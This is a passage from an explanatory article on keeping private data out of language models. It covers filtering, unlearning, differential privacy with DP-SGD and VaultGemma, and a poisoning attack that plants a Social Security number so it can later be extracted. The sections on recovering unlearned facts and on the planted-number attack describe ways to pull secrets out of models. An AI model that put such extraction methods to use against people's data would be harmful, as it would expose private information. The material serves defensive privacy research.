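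The practical case for filtering is roughly that a company can remove card numbers without a complete theory of privacy, and that the details filters handle best, such as account and identity numbers, are among the most useful to a thief. Brown and colleagues, who list Microsoft, PayPal and Mastercard among the companies that use filtering, accept that it suits details with a fixed format and reduces risk by some unknown amount, but they object to calling the result private.

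Part of their argument is also out of date. In 2022 they could reasonably assume that software could not infer why Bob was asking about custody, but a current language model used as a filter probably could. Still, no filter or human reader can recover context that is missing from the text, such as whether Alice has already told everyone.

### Removal after training

If a secret gets past the filters, the developer can try to remove it from the finished model. Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data, without the expense of retraining it from scratch.

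Hughes (2026) reported in *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember*, a Microsoft Research post of 30 November, that standard tests can make unlearning look more successful than it is. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) give the figures in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*. They taught Llama 3.2 3B facts about 200 invented authors, used four unlearning methods to remove two of them, and then tried to recover the facts about those two. They succeeded in 72.8% to 75.3% of tests with three of the methods and 84.3% with the fourth, which had also done worst on the standard measure of forgetting. Before any unlearning, the figure was 87.5%.

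These percentages are less reliable than they look because they come from 40 questions about two authors, and an automatic judge counted partial answers as successes. A person who checked ten of the judge's decisions agreed with seven. In two of the other three, the model made up a plausible but wrong answer and the judge counted it as a recovered fact.

Some correct answers could also be guesses. The paper's example of a recovered fact is that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which a model might infer from the name. To rule out guessing, the researchers would have to ask the same questions of a model never trained on those authors, but they compared their results with the model before unlearning. The result is good evidence that passing the standard tests does not prove a fact is gone, but weaker evidence about how much private information an attacker could recover from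 a commercial model.

*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model can often reconstruct a forgotten fact from related facts that it still has. Removing some of those related facts too made the forgetting considerably deeper while keeping the model useful. For private data, this raises the same difficulty as Alice's divorce, because someone has to decide which other facts reveal the secret. Habernal also warned that unlearning can change a model's behaviour elsewhere, including its safety.

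*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reports that, as far as its authors know, developers do not yet widely use unlearning in publicly released models. Training a new model without the document is more dependable, but that also fails if a copy remains in someone else's messages.

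## Training with differential privacy

Differential privacy puts a limit on the risk to a particular message, whereas deduplication and filtering only make leaks less likely. The developer adds random noise during training so that the finished model depends very little on whether any one item was in the training set.

### What the guarantee promises

Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, give the standard definition. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two neighbouring training sets D and D′ and any set S of possible results,

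Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Neighbouring training sets are identical except that one contains an item the other lacks. M(D) is the model that results from training on D, which varies from run to run because of the noise. S can be any group of models, such as all those that correctly complete "the database password is". The number ε (epsilon), often called the privacy budget, limits the ratio between the probabilities of getting a model in S with and without the item. At ε = 0 the two probabilities must be equal, apart from δ, and each unit added to ε multiplies the maximum ratio by about 2.7. The number δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for cases that exceed this maximum.

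Suppose an observer thinks there is a 1% chance that a certain email was in the training set, which is odds of 1 to 99. If ε = 2 and δ is negligible, what the observer learns from the model can multiply those odds by at most e², or about 7.4, which would raise the probability to about 7%. At ε = 8 the maximum multiplier is about 3,000, and the probability could rise from 1% to 97%. These limits hold for any attack and any number of queries, even if the attacker has the model's weights and knows the rest of the training set.

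Extracting a secret is harder than guessing whether an email was in the training data. If the email contains a random nine-digit number, an attacker whose model never trained on it has a one in a billion chance of naming the number in one guess. Training on the email with ε = 10 can raise that chance to at most one in 45,000, plus δ. A large ε can therefore still protect a long random secret, but it gives much less protection to a fact with only a few possible values, such as whether someone is pregnant.

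### How DP-SGD works

In ordinary training, a program takes a batch of examples and computes a gradient, the change to the weights that would make those examples more probable. Grigorenko, Stanojević and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy*, describe the usual private version, called differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. Each update has four steps:

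1. Compute a separate gradient gᵢ for each example in the batch.
2. Clip each gradient to a maximum length C, by dividing it by max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C), where ‖gᵢ‖ is its length.
3. Add the clipped gradients together, add random noise with standard deviation σC to every component, and divide by the number of examples.
4. Adjust the weights using this noisy average, and add the privacy loss from the update to a running total.

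Clipping is necessary because noise can only hide a contribution of limited size. An unusual password may produce a very large gradient because the model predicts it badly, and without clipping that gradient could stand out from any reasonable amount of noise. The model can still learn patterns that many examples share, because their gradients add up while the noise stays the same size. The running total of privacy loss matters because every update can reveal a little more about the training data. The developer either stops training when the privacy budget runs out or chooses the noise multiplier σ so that the planned number of updates fits within the budget.

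Handling each example separately also takes memory. Ullah, Aketi and colleagues (2026) report in *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping* that in leading implementations the extra memory grows with the batch size and the square of the sequence length, up to a limit set by the model's width. Their variant estimates the gradients' lengths instead of computing them exactly. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, it matched the usual method's performance with significantly less memory and computation.

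### The privacy unit

The definition does not specify what counts as one item. This choice, called the privacy unit, matters as much as ε. The unit can be a sequence of tokens, a whole document or everything one user contributed.

Suppose a developer guarantees ε = 2 for each sequence, and a secret occurs in ten of them. Removing the secret means removing all ten sequences, and each removal can change the probability of a result by a factor of up to e². Together they can change it by a factor of up to e²⁰, or about 485 million, so the guarantee for the secret is only ε = 20. An observer's confidence that the secret was in the training data could rise from 1% to near certainty, and the upper limit on the chance of guessing a nine-digit number in one try rises to almost 50%. Chua and colleagues note that tighter limits exist for DP-SGD, so this multiplication can overstate the privacy loss.

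A document-level guarantee covers a contract that is ten sequences long, but not ten copies of the contract in different folders. A user-level guarantee covers all of a person's messages, however many there are. The difference is large in real archives. In the Enron emails that Chua and colleagues used, the median sender had two records in the training set and the busiest had 5,049. With ε = 2 per record, the simple rule gives the busiest sender a total ε above 10,000, which is too large to guarantee any meaningful privacy.

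To protect users equally, a developer can draw a batch of users instead of a batch of records, average the gradients for each user's messages, and clip that average. Someone with 5,000 messages then has no more influence on an update than someone with two. This method requires knowing who wrote each message. A chat service or an employer usually has that information because each message comes from an account. Web text is much harder to divide by author, since one person may post under several names and other people may copy the posts.

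Even a user-level guarantee does not fully cover a secret that many people discuss. If Alice, Bob and Charlie from Brown and colleagues' example all mention the divorce, the secret appears in three users' data and its ε can triple. A password that a hundred employees have typed has almost no guarantee left. Quoted email threads cause the same problem, because one person's words then count as another person's data. The survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) also finds that related records and unclear boundaries between them make the guarantee hard to apply to text.

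### VaultGemma

Google released VaultGemma in September 2025. It has 1 billion weights and was then the largest open language model trained from scratch with differential privacy. Its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), reports a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in *VaultGemma*, the blog post announcing the model, that the model essentially does not learn a fact that occurred in only one sequence, but can learn one that occurred in many. They would prefer user-level protection where data clearly belongs to particular users. VaultGemma's protected sequences did not match even whole documents, because Google split long documents across several sequences and could include the same document up to seven times, with each copy counted separately. By the simple rule, a short page included seven times has a weaker guarantee,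 ε = 14.

Google gave VaultGemma the usual 50-token completion test on about a million training samples and found no exact or near matches, whereas every ordinary Gemma model it tested had memorized some text. If the samples were representative, the true match rate is probably below about three in a million. This is strong evidence about typical passages, but weaker evidence about the rare passages that have many copies in the training data.

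The privacy had a substantial cost in performance, as these benchmark scores from the technical report show:

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2% | 49.3% | not given |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

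Google says VaultGemma is about as useful as models trained without differential privacy roughly five years earlier. Some of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 may have causes other than differential privacy, since VaultGemma used the older Gemma 2 design and data.

Private training also needs a lot of computation. The amount of noise per update does not depend on the batch size, so developers use very large batches to reduce the noise's relative effect. Google trained VaultGemma, a very small model by current standards, on 2,048 of its own chips for 100,000 updates, with batches averaging about 518,000 sequences. The total was about 53 trillion tokens, or roughly four passes over a training set of 13 trillion. No larger language model pretrained with differential privacy seems to have appeared by December 2026.

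### Private fine-tuning

A company with valuable files would more likely fine-tune an existing model than train one from scratch, because fine-tuning is cheaper. The review *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023) reports that models such as BERT and GPT-2 lost only a modest amount of performance in early experiments with differential privacy.

The closest test to Samsung's situation comes from JetBrains, which makes programming tools. Grigorenko and colleagues fine-tuned a code-completion model with 4 billion weights on the company's internal code, with ε of about 30 per training example. Another language model rated quality on a scale from 0 to 1. The score rose from 0.676 before fine-tuning to 0.730 with differential privacy and 0.753 without it, so the private model kept about 70% of the improvement. Membership inference scored 0.606 against the private model and 0.901 against the ordinary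 one, where 0.5 is chance.

The private model trained on only 80,000 examples, because more would have exceeded the budget, while the ordinary model trained on 8 million, so some of the drop in membership inference success may come from the shorter training rather than the noise. JetBrains used the private model only for research.

User-level protection can degrade a model much more. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on up to ten emails from each Enron sender. The model's perplexity rose from 19.5 without privacy to 28.5 at ε = 8 and 35.2 at ε = 1. A larger model might degrade less, but a company that wants to protect each employee rather than each email risks a substantial loss in quality.

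### Models trained on phone typing

Google already uses differential privacy on users' text in its Android keyboard. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a new system in which phones upload encrypted training data to protected hardware on Google's servers. The hardware can decrypt the data only for programs Google published in advance, so outsiders can check how those programs add noise.

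The guarantee covers each device. In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, the new English model matched the existing one on typing speed and on how often users changed its suggestions. It trained in three weeks instead of two months and used a third of the privacy budget, which Google reports as 0.215 instead of 0.641 in a measure called zCDP. The reduction is smaller on the more familiar ε scale, from about 8.3 to 4.7 using the standard conversion with δ = 10⁻¹⁰.

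Much of the gain came from scheduling. Phones used to take part in training whenever they were charging and connected to Wi-Fi, and one device could contribute to as many as eight of the first 5,000 rounds. With all the data uploaded beforehand, the program could limit each device to three widely spaced rounds, so it needed less noise for the same privacy guarantee. But Google has used the system only for models with up to 10 million weights, a hundredth of VaultGemma's size.

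### Rare facts and rare secrets

The noise makes rare facts hard to learn for the same reason that it protects rare secrets. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, had models write encyclopedia articles and measured how many of their claims were correct. On recent AI topics, the private model, VaultGemma, averaged 43.2%, while Gemma 3 1B averaged 51.9%. On science topics the scores were 39.5% and 50.4%, and VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2 XL, even though the articles dated from after GPT-2's release. VaultGemma often wrote something false instead of leaving out what it had failed to learn.

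The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, on new articles. On AI topics that were new to it, ordinary fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 32.9% to 37.7%, but accuracy was only 31.6% after private fine-tuning at ε = 8. The model retained knowledge from its original training. A hospital using differential privacy could therefore teach a model the style of its notes more easily than the details of a rare treatment.

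In another test, Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts. When ε was 13 or below, the model learned none of them, even those that occurred 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data. The formal privacy guarantee is almost nonexistent for text repeated 60 times, so noise can protect repeated text much better than the guarantee implies. But the test had only five facts at each level of repetition, and VaultGemma does learn facts that occur often enough.

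### The dispute over private training

Supporters of differential privacy argue that it provides a proof, while filtering and deduplication provide only test results. A new attack can show that an old test was too optimistic, but it cannot break the mathematical limit if the developer has implemented the method correctly. In *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, a talk on Google's tools, Sinha (2026) says that VaultGemma proves the method works at production scale. The keyboard is better evidence for that, since VaultGemma's performance is so far behind.

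*Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining* (Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini, 2022) objects mainly to calling a model private when only its fine-tuning used differential privacy. Such a model can still leak a phone number from the web pages it was pretrained on. That is a good reason not to call the model private, but it doesn't suggest that private messages in the fine-tuning data are unprotected.

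Their criticism of the benchmarks matters more to a company. Differentially private fine-tuning appears to lose little accuracy partly because researchers test it on "private" data that resembles the public data the model has already learned from. In one common pair of image datasets, every category in the private set also occurs in the public one. Medical records may have no such counterpart on the web. JetBrains had a favourable case because its model had already trained on public code, with a focus on the same programming language. Other software companies might be in a similar position.

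Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini also point out that a guarantee about the finished model does not stop a cloud provider from seeing the text during training or use. Such access was Samsung's first worry in 2023. Google's protected hardware is one way to address this, although Daly and colleagues acknowledge that such hardware has known security limitations.

The critics call ε = 8 "fairly weak", and JetBrains' ε of 30 allows a factor of about 10 trillion. That guarantee is useless against membership inference, so the company has to rely on its test, which measured average risk and could miss a few exposed files. But a large ε can be acceptable for secrets that are hard enough to guess. If a random access key of 20 letters and digits occurs in only one training example, it has so many possible values that even ε = 30 leaves an attacker almost no chance of extracting it, apart from δ.

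### A planted number

In *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (June 2026), Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues reported an attack that they say bypasses differential privacy. They planted a nine-digit Social Security number in GPT-2 Small's training data, added records with the same wording but different numbers, and manipulated training to make the wrong numbers less probable. Without differential privacy, the attack raised the model's probability of outputting the true number from 7% to 92%.

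When the model was trained with DP-SGD, its most likely completion was never the true number. The researchers then took a list of candidate numbers and measured how much less probable each became when they changed some of its digits. The true number should stand out in this test because the model assigns it a much higher probability than similar numbers. It ranked first only when the noise added in training was so small that the paper lists ε as infinite, which means there was no privacy guarantee.

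At ε = 10, the strictest setting Al Mamun and colleagues tested, the true number only reached the top 100, with a below-average score. If the attack had ranked all billion possible numbers, the guarantee would allow it to place the right one in its top 100 only about 0.2% of the time, plus δ, so success would be suspicious. The paper does not give δ or the length of the list, and it describes the privacy unit only as a training record. But a number with a below-average score is unlikely to reach the top 100 unless the list is short, and reaching the top 100 of a short list is unremarkable, so the experiment does not contradict the guarantee.

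The paper does show how easily a developer could use DP-SGD and get no protection. At ε = 10 the model was nearly useless, with a loss of 4.81, compared with 0.71 at the lowest noise level. A developer who reduced the noise until the model worked well would have lost the privacy guarantee. VaultGemma did better at ε = 2, but it was trained with batches thousands of times larger than the 64 records used in the paper's other GPT-2 experiments. A company that says it trained with DP-SGD has not committed to any particular level of privacy unless it also states ε, δ and the privacy unit.

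### Protecting only the outputs

DP-SGD protects secrets even from someone who has the weights, but users of a deployed model usually see only its outputs, as *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) points out. A method that protects only the outputs might reduce the model's performance less.

*Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (Segal, Elovici and Shabtai, February 2026) proposed such a method. It combines models fine-tuned on different data and keeps the result close to each of them. In the simplest version, the combined model takes the smaller of two models' probabilities for each possible next token, then rescales these smaller values to add up to 1. If only one model has memorized a password, the other's lower probabilities make the combined model less likely to output it.

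The simple version may not be enough. In an example with ten possible tokens, where one model gives a memorized token a probability of 0.91 and the other gives every token 0.1, it still gives the memorized token 0.53. Segal and colleagues instead compare each probability with what is typical for that model, which reduces the figure to 0.15. They also undo most of fine-tuning's changes to the original model's token probabilities, keeping only the few that affect the output most. They report strong protection against extraction with minimal loss of performance.

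Their proof is narrower than differential privacy's. It relies on assumptions about how fine-tuning changes a model, and the combined output is safe only if at least one of the models is safe for that prompt. A password that a hundred employees mention would probably be in both models' training data. Anyone who stole the weights could also query each model separately. The method is better suited to a company that keeps its weights secure and wants to protect secrets that occur in only one part of its data.
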